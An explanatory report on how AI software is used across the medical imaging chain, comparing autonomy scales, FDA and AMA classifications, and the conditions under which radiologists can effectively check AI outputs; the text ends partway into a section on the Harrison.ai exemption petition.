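# Assistance, autonomy and human oversight in AI-enabled medical imaging

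## How a medical image is made and read

Medical imaging produces pictures of the inside of the body to find disease, measure it or guide treatment. Its main techniques are X-ray, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and nuclear medicine. Radiologists are the doctors who specialise in interpreting the pictures. Artificial intelligence (AI), which in this field usually means neural networks trained on large collections of earlier images, is now used in most of the steps between the patient's arrival at the scanner and the treating doctor's decision. The software advises a person at some of these steps and does the work itself at others, where people see only the result.

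An example shows where those steps fall. A former smoker comes in for a low-dose CT scan of the chest to look for early lung cancer. Friebe's *AI in radiology and interventions* (2025) notes that the United States Preventive Services Task Force recommends this test every year for eligible adults. The examination follows a sequence that this report calls the imaging chain.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees the output |
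|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The patient and the scanner settings | Raw signals | Nobody, in readable form |
| Reconstruction | Raw signals | Cross-sectional images | The radiographer, then the reader |
| Enhancement | Reconstructed images | Cleaner or sharper images | The reader |
| Analysis | Images | Marks, measurements, alerts | Usually the reader |
| Reading | Images, earlier scans, patient history, software output | An interpretation | The reader |
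| Reporting | The interpretation | A written report | The referring doctor, often the patient |
| Decision | The report and the rest of the patient's record | Treatment, more tests or nothing | The doctor and the patient |

The reader in the table is the clinician, usually a radiologist, who interprets the images.

### From the patient to the picture

To acquire an image, a radiographer first positions the patient on the table and chooses which part of the body to scan, how fast and at what dose. In CT, an X-ray tube then circles the patient while detectors on the far side record how much radiation gets through at each angle. In MRI, which uses no X-rays, a strong magnet and pulses of radio waves cause hydrogen nuclei in the body to give off faint radio signals, which coils around the patient pick up. AI now helps centre the patient, set the scan range and adjust the dose in CT, and helps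 choose the series of measurements in MRI. The radiographer can check most of this by looking. For example, if the software has set the scan to stop halfway down the lungs, the radiographer can see the error on the console before the scan starts.

A CT scanner's raw record is an enormous table of detector readings, and nobody can find a lung in it by eye. Reconstruction is the computation that turns those readings into an image. For decades scanner software did this with fixed mathematical procedures. Newer software adds neural networks that have learned from earlier scans what images of bodies tend to look like, so the scanner can work with less data or noisier data. Patients get a shorter MRI examination or a smaller dose of radiation in CT. GE's AIR Recon DL and Siemens' Deep Resolve use this method for MRI, and Canon's AiCE uses it for CT. Friebe describes the MRI versions as routine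 on new systems and many upgrades. A hospital may therefore get reconstruction AI with its scanner without setting out to buy AI. In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) cite equipment makers' practice of adding AI software to hardware they already sell as one reason why radiology has so much AI.

Enhancement removes noise, sharpens edges or changes the contrast in an existing image. Both steps come before any reader sees the scan. Both also rest on the assumption, described in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), that the new patient's data resemble the data on which the developers trained the network. Delfino and colleagues work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, but write in their own names. They warn that when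 the assumption fails, the image may still look excellent. The network can supply general knowledge of anatomy, but it cannot add information about the patient that the scanner did not collect. A reader who does not know that AI has processed the image is also less likely to take the processing into account.

Radiologists never turned detector readings into CT slices by hand, so when a neural network does this reconstruction, it replaces an older program and no person has lost a task. But the common assurance that a clinician remains in charge means less here than it seems to, because the clinician takes charge only once the image exists. Friebe sorted the steps of several imaging procedures by how far AI could take them over. He puts reconstruction among those that software can carry out from end to end under human oversight, a category he reserves for steps with low residual risk to the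 patient. However, oversight of a finished image does little against a fault that does not show in it.

### From the picture to the decision

Analysis covers software that searches the images for abnormalities or measures what is there. For the former smoker, a product called qCT Lung could do both. According to its maker's release, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), the software helps physicians find lung nodules (small round spots, most of them harmless) between 4 and 30 mm across, characterises their texture, spiky edges and calcium content, and measures their diameter and volume. A companion product scores the calcium in the heart's arteries from the same scan and puts the patient in one of four risk groups, even if the doctor ordered the scan only for the lungs. In *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,016 US authorisations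 and found that this kind of measurement, known as quantitative image analysis, was the most common application, although its share had recently fallen.

Triage software only marks examinations as urgent so that a reader opens them sooner. a2z Radiology AI (2026), which sells such software, has three FDA-cleared devices that together flag 26 kinds of finding on CT of the abdomen and pelvis. Lee and Youn point out that an emergency physician or a neurologist may respond to an alert, so the radiologist is not always the first to act on it.

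These outputs differ in how easily a person can check them. A mark on a nodule is easy to check because the reader can look at the marked spot. A volume is harder because the reader has to outline the nodule slice by slice to repeat the measurement. A nodule that the software failed to mark is the hardest, since the reader will catch it only by searching the scan as if the software were absent.

Reading is that search and the judgement that follows. The reader scrolls through the images, compares them with earlier scans, considers the patient's history and decides what the spots and shadows mean. People have always done this step, so AI that took it over would replace them in the ordinary sense of the word.

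The reader then writes the report, traditionally by dictation. Reporting assistants such as Nuance PowerScribe Copilot and Rad AI now help with drafting and administrative work. a2z-Drafter, which a2z Radiology AI sells in Europe, works from the scan itself. It detects 182 kinds of finding on CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and helps draft a report for the radiologist to review. The company states that the physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis. That is how people should use the product, but only observation can show how thoroughly a busy radiologist rereads a scan with a finished draft on the screen.

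In the last step, the referring doctor and the patient decide on a biopsy, a repeat scan in a few months, or no further action. Even a correct report can fail to help the patient at this stage. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* says that more than 1.6 million lung nodules are identified in the US each year and claims that up to half never get the follow-up that guidelines recommend. The company sells follow-up software, so its figure deserves some caution.

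How much an AI imaging tool decides does not show how well a person can check it, though arguments about these tools tend to confuse the two. A nodule detector decides little, and a reader can check its marks. Reconstruction software makes no diagnosis, but every later step depends on its output, which is harder to check than anything else in the chain. Software that reports an examination as normal without a reader decides a great deal, but the images stay on file and a radiologist could still review them later.

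### Counting the errors

Any check on accuracy needs a reference standard, the best available determination of what the patient has. This may come from a biopsy, a different kind of scan, or the consensus of an expert panel. In laboratory tests, engineers scan a phantom, an object built to stand in for part of the body, with a known number of lesions.

In an invented example, 1,000 people have a chest CT and 20 of them have lung cancer by the reference standard, a prevalence of 2%. The software flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease it flags, is 90%. It passes 882 of the 980 people without cancer, so its specificity, the share of people without the disease it passes, is also 90%. The other 98 are false alarms. In total, it flags 116 people, of whom 18 have cancer, so a flag is correct about 16% of the time. Of the 884 people it passes, 882 are free of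 cancer, so a pass is correct 99.8% of the time.

That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that cleared every patient without analysing the images would be right 98% of the time and find no cancers. The 16% depends on how common cancer is among the patients. In a clinic where 200 in every 1,000 patients have cancer, the same software would flag 180 of them along with 80 healthy people, and 69% of its flags would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals if the scanners or the patients differ. The reference standard matters too, because a study that treats a panel of radiologists' readings as the right answers cannot show that the software found something the panel missed.

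Three more terms apply to screening programmes, which examine people without symptoms. In double reading, which many European breast screening programmes use, two readers interpret the same examination, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles any disagreement. Recall means inviting a screened person back for further tests because something looked suspicious; most people recalled from breast screening turn out not to have cancer. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a negative screening and the next scheduled one. Some interval cancers grew quickly after the screening, and others were already visible on the earlier images. Programmes do not biopsy the thousands of people with normal results, so they learn of many missed cancers only by tracking interval cancers.

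### How a device reaches the market

The US FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the riskiest. Most radiological imaging devices fall in class II and reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The manufacturer must supply performance data but usually does not need to run a new clinical trial. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, which creates a new device type. Other companies can then cite that device as a predicate, and BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes AI software moving from the De Novo route to the 510(k) for this reason. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence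 of safety and effectiveness.

Whatever the route, the FDA authorises a device for a stated use, which can be very broad. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging devices enter the US market on the basis of laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality, with a general indication such as producing images of the whole body. The manufacturer generally does not have to show how well a reader can find, for example, a small liver tumour on those images, but it may choose to submit such evidence and claim the narrower use.

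The European Union has no single agency like the FDA. A manufacturer must put a CE mark on its device to declare that it meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent organisation called a notified body must first assess the evidence. A product can have a different status in each system. a2z-Drafter, for example, has a CE mark in class IIb, the EU's second-highest risk class, but it has no FDA clearance and is not on sale in the US. A competitor's report-drafting software has so far received a Breakthrough Device Designation, which *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced in November. That status gives a company closer contact with the FDA during review but does not permit it to sell the device.

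### How many devices there are

By the end of December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices, including 331 that year. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the total, or 76.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Lee and Youn, working from the same FDA list, found that radiology's share of new authorisations peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

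A newer count in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) lists 1,614 devices by September 2026, 1,230 of them in radiology. Of the total, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. According to Mesko, none of them uses generative AI, which composes new text or images. His figure for 2025 is 335, above the earlier 331, probably because, as MedTech Dive notes, the FDA sometimes adds older devices to its list. The FDA has never presented the list as comprehensive.

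These totals count authorisations, so an updated version of an old product counts again if it was newly authorised, and a device counts even if no hospital ever bought it. The totals are also a poor measure of benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every device on the FDA's list in early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that about 1% of the radiology devices had a prospective trial. Such a search will miss unregistered and unpublished work, but it would have to miss a great deal to change the conclusion that few devices have been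 tested in this way.

Performance after installation is no better documented. In December 2026 ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical equipment, announced an FDA contract to build a public system for tracking AI-enabled devices in American hospitals. The system is to start with 12 months of data from hospitals that ECRI has yet to recruit. One of its vice presidents said hospitals report having no consistent way of knowing whether the AI tools they have installed work as intended.

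## What counts as assistance and what counts as autonomy

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices gives each product's maker and authorisation date, but a hospital cannot tell from it how much a product does on its own. AI is generally called assistive if a clinician must interpret its output before the output has any effect, and autonomous if it reaches a clinical conclusion without a clinician taking part at that moment. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* uses the two words in much the same way. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* gives two examples from radiology. A tool that shows a radiologist the probability of an abnormality on an X-ray is assistive, while one that picks out the normal X-rays and writes their reports without a radiologist is autonomous.

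Some AI imaging products fall between assistance and autonomy. Software can move a scan up a worklist, give a tumour a score or propose a biopsy, and a clinician has a different role in each case. Researchers, regulators and the people who write billing codes have therefore drawn up scales with more than two levels. These scales often classify the same product differently, mostly because they measure different things.

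### Scales borrowed from driving

Most medical autonomy scales copy the one that the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote for cars. It runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself. In the middle of the scale, the car drives, but a person must be ready to take over.

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak adapted the idea to medicine in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (2020). Their research group's summary, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, explains that a product's intended autonomy is a critical part of its risk and that nobody had defined the range in any detail. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list the five levels by name. With mammography as the example, they work roughly like this:

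1. **Data presentation.** The software highlights a region of the mammogram, and the clinician does the rest.
2. **Clinical decision support.** The software gives a risk score, which the clinician interprets and acts on.
3. **Conditional automation.** The software itself recommends for or against a biopsy, and a clinician is available as backup.
4. **High automation.** The software makes the recommendation with no clinician as backup, but only for a limited group of patients or settings.
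5. **Full automation.** The software does the same with no such limit.

A product's level of autonomy depends on who monitors the patient and responds, who takes over if the software cannot handle a situation, and how narrow the setting is. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* lists almost the same three factors as the main determinants of the risk from autonomy.

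Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Levels of Autonomous Radiology*, applied the driving scale to radiology alone. All four work at DeepTek, a company in India that develops imaging AI. Their scale has six levels:

- **Level 0, no automation.** The radiologist does everything by hand, from acquiring the image to analysing it.
- **Level 1, radiologist assistance.** Machines store the images and help with chores such as adjusting contrast or stitching scans together.
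- **Level 2, partial automation.** Software prioritises examinations and may extract features from the images, but no diagnosis is final until a radiologist approves it.
- **Level 3, conditional automation.** Software diagnoses without supervision as long as the case meets the conditions for which its developers trained it. A radiologist must be available for cases that do not.
- **Level 4, high automation.** Software makes the decisions and calls in a person only for complex cases.
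- **Level 5, full automation.** Software handles the case from the first diagnosis to the written report.

Ghuwalewala and colleagues do not seem to expect radiology to reach level 5, the top of their scale. After describing that level, they write that AI will prepare preliminary diagnoses and reports under supervision and that human radiologists will make the final decision, an arrangement that is level 2 on their scale.

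Software at the upper levels that works alone until it meets a difficult case must also be able to recognise that the case is difficult. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) makes this an explicit requirement of its own scale, which runs from 0 to 4. At level 3 nobody watches continuously, so the system must detect when its output might be wrong and request help. If it is confident in a wrong output, it will not alert the human backup.

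Verdicchio and Perin object to dividing the work between "clinician" and "AI". A neural network learns from images that doctors have already classified, and its designers decide what error rate they will accept. Many people have therefore shaped a decision that the scale attributes to the software alone. This is a good argument for holding those people responsible when something goes wrong. It is a weaker objection to the scales as descriptions, because they are meant to record whether anyone is present when a particular patient's result comes out, and the designers are not.

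A buyer learns very little from a supplier's description of a product as "level 2", because level numbers mean different things on different scales. At level 2 of the radiology scale, a radiologist approves every diagnosis. At level 2 of the scale that Festor and colleagues use, software changes a patient's drug dose while a doctor continually checks. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes another scale, on which level 2 means that AI separates normal examinations from abnormal ones.

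### The American billing taxonomy

American doctors bill insurers using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Appendix S of CPT classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. In 2021, when the AMA's editorial panel first took up the taxonomy, CPT had one AI code. The panel has now accepted 43 for the code years 2021 to 2028, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

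The original taxonomy in the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) classed the "work performed by the machine". Assistive software detected relevant data, augmentative software analysed or quantified data, and autonomous software interpreted data and drew conclusions without a physician taking part at the time. The first two kinds required a physician to interpret the output and write a report. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, who helped write the taxonomy, gave examples of each kind in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022). Their assistive example was computer-aided detection on mammograms, which points to something the physician might otherwise miss without reducing the physician's work. Their augmentative example was software that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan, and their autonomous example was a test that examines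 photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

The distinction between detecting and analysing was weak, since software cannot detect a nodule without analysing the image. The AMA acknowledges that applicants and reviewers had particular trouble distinguishing assistive from augmentative.

In May 2026 the panel rewrote the definitions around what comes out of the software and how clinicians use it. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* now turns on the "derived parameter", meaning an output in the form of a number or a category, such as an index, score or classification:

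- **Assistive** software provides clinically relevant data but derives no parameter and draws no conclusion. A physician must interpret the output and report on it.
- **Augmentative** software derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input. Adding, averaging or measuring is not enough. The software still offers no independent interpretation.
- **Autonomous** software derives parameters and generates its own clinical interpretation without a physician taking part at the time.

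The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels according to the physician's role. At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must decide whether to act on it. At level II, the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it begins. At level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a physician intervenes. The AMA still expects physicians to oversee level III software, but this oversight is closer to monitoring a product's performance than to approving each result, because physicians check whether treatment is meeting its goals "typically over multiple interventions".

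"Assistive" has a narrower meaning in Appendix S than in ordinary speech. A heart-risk score is probably augmentative under the appendix, although most people would call it assistive if a doctor interprets it before acting.

The old text gave a "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of a conclusion that autonomous software might reach, but the new text lists "likelihood of", "suggestive of" and "risk for" as typical wording for assistive software. The new text also drops the requirement that a physician interpret and report every augmentative output. It notes that existing codes usually cover the physician's work, which matters to a company hoping for a separate payment.

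Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026) is a blog post made up mostly of two chatbots' reviews of the revision. It is a weak authority, but the AMA's wording supports its main complaint, which is that the appendix gives no procedure for choosing a category and some outputs seem to fit two. The AMA lists "risk for" under assistive software and "risk scores" under augmentative software, so a product that reports a patient's risk for heart failure as a number could be classified as either.

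Other outputs seem to fit no category. The lung software in the earlier example measures a nodule's volume. On a literal reading, it cannot be assistive because a volume is a derived parameter. It cannot be augmentative either, because a volume is only a measurement. The panel presumably means to count such products as assistive but does not make this clear.

### The FDA's device types

The FDA does not rank imaging software by autonomy. It sorts products into device types by intended use, the purpose and user for which it authorises them. Four types cover most software that looks for disease in radiological images, and the FDA's classification regulations define them closely:

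- **Computer-aided detection (CADe)** marks places on an image that may be abnormal. It does not recommend a diagnosis or sort patients by urgency.
- **Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx)** describes a lesion that somebody has already found, for example by estimating how suspicious it is for cancer.
- **Combined detection and diagnosis (CADe/x)** finds the abnormality, shows where it is and describes it.
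- **Computer-aided triage (CADt)** notifies clinicians that a scan may need urgent attention. It does not mark a location on the original image and does not remove any examination from the queue.

The combined type exists for products such as ProFound AI, which is used in mammography. According to *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a briefing from NICE, England's health technology assessor, the software detects suspicious features and scores how likely each one is to be malignant. The score is harder to check than the detection, because the image doesn't show whether a lesion's chance of being cancer is 40% or 60%.

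All four types leave the reading to a clinician. Software that replaces the clinician's reading needs a different regulatory route, so the retinal test, IDx-DR, went through the De Novo process and has its own device type.

### Four questions in one ranking

The table shows how each step differs from the next on each scale. The numbers in the first row come from Bitterman, Aerts and Mak.

| Scale | Steps | What the output is | Who acts on it | Whether a person can step in | How wide the domain is |
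|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | 1 to 5 | Separates 1 from 2 | Separates 2 from 3 | Separates 3 from 4 | Separates 4 from 5 |
| Ghuwalewala and colleagues | 0 to 5 | Separates 1 from 2 and 4 from 5 | Separates 2 from 3 | Helps separate 3 from 4 | Helps separate 3 from 4 |
| AMA, Appendix S | Assistive, augmentative, autonomous I to III | Separates the three main categories | Separates I from II | Separates II from III | Plays no part |
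| FDA device types | CADe, CADx, CADe/x, CADt, unranked | Separates all four | A clinician in every case | A clinician reads every examination | Depends on each product's intended use |

Each step up the scale of Bitterman, Aerts and Mak changes something different. That works if products gain independence in the same order, but there is no reason to expect that they will. IDx-DR gives its result with no clinician involved, yet it looks for only one disease in one kind of photograph. The same facts about it can lead to different classifications. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* puts it at full automation, the highest level, but its narrow domain would put it one level lower. Under Appendix S, it appears to fit the lowest of the three autonomous levels, because a doctor still has to act on the result.

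Some newer proposals treat the questions separately. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with medical robots, recommends reporting four things: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who has authority over it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* grades autonomy and risk separately. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, argues for grading each function of a product, since a device may be independent in one task and closely supervised in another. He notes that his framework has not been empirically validated. These schemes describe products better than a single number does, but a billing code or purchasing rule needs a simpler answer than a profile of four grades.

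### Hard cases

Triage software looks like the mildest form of AI in radiology, and the usual argument for this view is that a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Ghuwalewala and colleagues place prioritisation at level 2. Festor and colleagues put software that detects strokes and alerts physicians at level 1, where a malfunction should have little effect on decisions.

Software that moves some scans forward in a radiologist's queue delays others. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist takes ten minutes per scan and a patient with a bleed in the brain is fifth in line, so the reading would start after 40 minutes. If the software misses the bleed and flags six scans further back, those six go first and the patient waits 100 minutes. The patient's scan is still in the queue, and the radiologist may well find the bleed on opening it, but by then the patient has waited an extra hour without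 anyone deciding that they could.

When software triages scans, the radiologist can still open them in a different order, but the software gives no reason to do so. Writers therefore disagree about whether triage is assistive or autonomous. *Valuing diagnostic AI* lists triaging data for a physician's attention as assistive work but also counts direct triage recommendations as autonomous. *From Algorithm to Bedside* allows imaging prioritisation with mandatory human review but advises against unsupervised patient triage unless there is formal evidence and governance for it. However, a radiologist who reviews a scan does not necessarily review its place in the queue. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a society of regulatory professionals, defines a device as autonomous if people have no means to intervene in time. By that test, the software may be autonomous when it delays less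 urgent scans, even though its identification of urgent ones is supervised.

Triage labels can also come close to a reading of the image. DeepHealth, which makes mammography software, collected data on 519,281 screening mammograms from 151 sites that used a CADt product. The product labels each mammogram "suspicious" or "not suspicious" based on a numerical score. A reader who sees "not suspicious" therefore learns the software's assessment of the patient as well as the mammogram's place in the queue.

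Level I software in Appendix S counts as autonomous even though, as with CADe/x products, which are called assistive, nothing happens until a physician agrees. With CADe/x, a radiologist interprets the images with the software's help. With the retinal test, no specialist looks at the photographs, and the result may go to a family doctor. Family doctors can reject the result, but most have no training in reading retinal photographs and would have little basis for doing so. A radiologist looking at a marked mammogram can see why the software might be wrong. Both physicians can reject the software's conclusion, so a scale based only on who makes the final decision treats the two cases alike.

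Software that reports only normal examinations and passes every other case to a radiologist is difficult to classify. On the radiology scale, it could be level 3, because it works only under set conditions, or level 4, because people see only the cases it passes on. For the patients it clears, it could be level 5, because it completes their reports. The AMA's Appendix S is no easier to apply. It defines its autonomous levels by how an action begins and who can stop it, but a normal report usually leads to no action, so there is no impending treatment to cancel. If the report is wrong, the harm comes from not ordering a test or an operation that the patient needed.

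A single product can also change roles from one patient to the next. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes a proposal by Leibig and colleagues in which software reports the cases it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to clinicians without showing them its predictions. If a clinician then misses a lesion that the software detected with high confidence, the software warns them. So one patient's case is read only by the software, another's only by a clinician, and a third's by a clinician whom the software warns. No single level describes the product, which supports Shujaat's case for grading functions. The paper criticises the proposal for choosing cases by the software's confidence and predictions alone, because the clinical context matters too. Few of these scales address this dispute over who or what should decide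 when the software works alone.

AI reconstruction produces no findings or recommendations. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak would have to classify it as data presentation, if they included it at all. It fits best at level 1 of the radiology scale, alongside contrast adjustment. Frank and colleagues mention "simple image reconstruction" only as something that adds less value than the analysis they want to classify. None of the FDA's four types covers it either, because the agency reviews it as part of the scanner or as image-processing software. Yet the network runs from start to finish without a person. The scales rank it low or leave it out because they measure how close software comes to a diagnosis, and reconstruction happens much earlier, when the image is made.

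### Autonomy and checkability

Two separate measures make these cases easier to sort. The degree of autonomy is how far the software's output takes effect before a clinician decides what to do about it. Checkability is how well a person can detect an error in the output for a particular patient in time to act on it. The degree of autonomy depends mostly on how a hospital arranges the work, while checkability depends on what evidence the person has besides the software's output and whether they have the skill and time to use it.

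A hospital can change how autonomous its software is without changing how easily the software's reports can be checked. Suppose it buys software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own, and then requires a radiologist to sign every report. The software is now less autonomous. Its reports are as easy to check as before, because the X-rays were always on file, but a radiologist now has a duty to check them.

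If a hospital requires a radiologist to sign off every AI reconstruction, the software becomes less autonomous on paper, but the radiologist still has no way to notice that the network has smoothed away a small lesion. The radiologist sees only the image the network produced, which may simply look like healthy tissue, and normally has no second image of the same patient at the same moment to compare it with.

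Products with the same autonomy also differ in how easily a reader can check their outputs, as can two outputs of one product. ProFound AI's mark and score reach the same reader at the same time, and neither takes effect until the reader decides. The reader can check the mark by looking at the image, but checking the scores would mean collecting many lesions scored at, say, 40% and counting how many turned out to be cancer. That is system-level supervision, in which people test and monitor the software's overall performance rather than check each patient's result. It can show that the scores are sound on average, but not whether the reader should trust the score on the screen.

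Autonomy still matters. If two products are equally hard to check, the one that acts without waiting for anybody can do harm sooner, and Festor and colleagues are right that more autonomy tends to go with more risk. But low autonomy is not evidence that somebody is checking. A clinician who makes the final decision has the authority to overrule the software, but may have no way of knowing when to do so.

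## What a human check needs in order to work

A radiologist who signs a report accepts responsibility for it, but the signature does not record how carefully they looked at the images or whether they could have noticed a software mistake. "Human review" can mean a careful rereading or a quick approval, and a quick approval gives the patient very little protection.

Review is effective if the reviewer has a realistic chance of detecting an error in a particular patient's result and correcting it before it does harm. A hospital could test this by giving reviewers old scans with a mix of correct outputs and known errors. An effective reviewer would change the wrong outputs far more often than the right ones. Signatures alone would not distinguish that reviewer from one who approves everything, including the errors.

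*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring human oversight does not prove that any takes place. It recommends examining how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, why, and how long they spend, but warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a good sign. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and a reader overrules it 50 times. The reader may have caught every error, or may have overruled 50 correct outputs and missed every error. The correction rate is 5% either way, so someone has to check the individual cases to find out which happened.

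### Five conditions

To check one patient's result effectively, a reviewer needs enough time, the right competence, the power to change the result, evidence independent of the software's output, and feedback that reveals errors.

Without independent evidence, a reviewer can accept or reject the software's answer but cannot test it. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) draw on studies in which AI advised people on a decision and explained its advice. They similarly argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. For example, if software reports that a maze has a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check the claim, unless the software also draws the path for them to follow.

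Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 decision tasks. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. In the 24 tasks where the explanation did not allow this, joint performance beat both in only three, and in those three people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and none of the tasks involved reading medical images, so the results support the idea that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer, but don't show how radiologists behave. Still, a coloured map of the regions that most influenced a cancer score has the weakness they describe, because it doesn't show the reader whether the score is right.

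A check will not happen if nobody has time for it in the working day. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, lists time and mental effort among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. Three minutes of checking per scan adds two hours over 40 scans. The check must also come before the output takes effect.

Competence means the reviewer could do the task unaided, or at least recognise when it has gone wrong. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026), the main professional body for American radiologists, wants the primary users of detection and diagnosis software to be people who can interpret the images without it. A family doctor who receives the result of an automated retinal test would not usually meet that standard.

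The reviewer must also be able to change what happens. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this causal power. They warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A radiologist's correction would be a pseudo-option if it arrived after another doctor had acted on the software's alert.

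Radiologists need feedback because many errors can't be seen when the scan is read. A radiologist who wrongly agrees with the software that a nodule is harmless will find out only if someone tells them about a later cancer diagnosis. That news comes too late to help the patient, but without it a radiologist can spend years trusting the software too much or too little.

The conditions of time, competence and power come fairly directly from the literature on oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act also requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. The condition of independent evidence is a synthesis of Fok and Weld's argument and a broader condition from Sterz and colleagues, "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and act on it. Treating feedback as a separate condition is also a synthesis,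 as is the list of five. Sterz and colleagues include two further conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, which mean that the overseer must be able to stay attentive and must want to prevent harm. These matter in any reading room, but they do little to distinguish one imaging step from another.

### The conditions applied to five outputs

The entries in this table are judgements based on how each output arises. They do not come from experiments with readers.

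| Output | Independent evidence | Time | Competence | Power to change the result | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ outline drawn over a scan | The scan under the line | Short, though it grows with the number of slices | Ordinary knowledge of anatomy | Redraw the line | Immediate, since a bad fit is visible |
| Detected lung nodule | The scan confirms a spot but often not its nature | Seconds to find the spot, weeks or months to learn what it is | A radiologist's normal training | Dismiss it or order more tests | From a biopsy or repeat scan, if the patient has one |
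| Coronary flow estimate from CT | The scan shows the narrowing but not the flow | Needs a separate test | Nobody can judge the number by eye | Disregard it or order the test | Only from patients who have the test |
| Scan that triage software did not flag | The whole scan, once someone opens it | The delay comes before the check | A radiologist's normal training | Report the finding, but not undo the wait | Only if someone compares flags with final reports |
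| Reconstructed image | Normally none, since the raw signals are unreadable | More time does not help | Training cannot recover what the image lacks | Repeat the scan, given a reason to | Rare and indirect |

Outlining an organ is the clearest example in imaging of a task that is slow to do but quick to check. The software traces the edge, and the reader can see at a glance where the line crosses into the wrong tissue. Checking is harder where two organs of similar brightness touch, because the reader may not be sure where the edge is either.

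A reader can check that a nodule marked by the AI exists but often can't tell from one scan whether it is cancer. Nodules the AI didn't mark are harder to check. Fok and Weld note a similar asymmetry in mazes, where a person can quickly see that a proposed path runs into a wall, but that doesn't prove that no other path exists.

The coronary estimate is even harder to check. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) lists a newly cleared product of this kind in October. The software estimates fractional flow reserve, which is the blood pressure beyond a narrowing in a heart artery divided by the pressure before it. Cardiologists usually take a value of 0.80 or below as a sign that the narrowing restricts blood flow. A reader can see the narrowing on the CT scan and might question a normal value for a severe one, but cannot see whether the ratio is 0.78 or 0.84. To measure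 it, a cardiologist threads a wire with a pressure sensor into the artery. The software is meant largely to spare patients that procedure, so a hospital that checked every estimate this way would have little reason to use it.

When AI triage fails to flag a scan that it should have, the radiologist who later opens the scan still has the evidence and skill to read it, so the check fails only because it comes too late. A radiologist reading an AI-reconstructed image lacks the evidence to check it, because there is nothing independent to compare it with.

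A reconstructed image fails at the start, because the reader has nothing independent to compare it with.

### The Harrison.ai petition

The claim that radiologists will catch the software's errors came under unusually public scrutiny in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, petitioned the FDA for a partial exemption from 510(k) review. The exemption would have covered the four device types that detect, diagnose or triage. Under the terms in the FDA's notice (Federal Register, 2025), a manufacturer with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could bring out new products of those types without another review. A manufacturer of triage software would need an earlier triage clearance to do the same. In exchange, manufacturers would have to monitor their products after sale, disclose more about them and train users.

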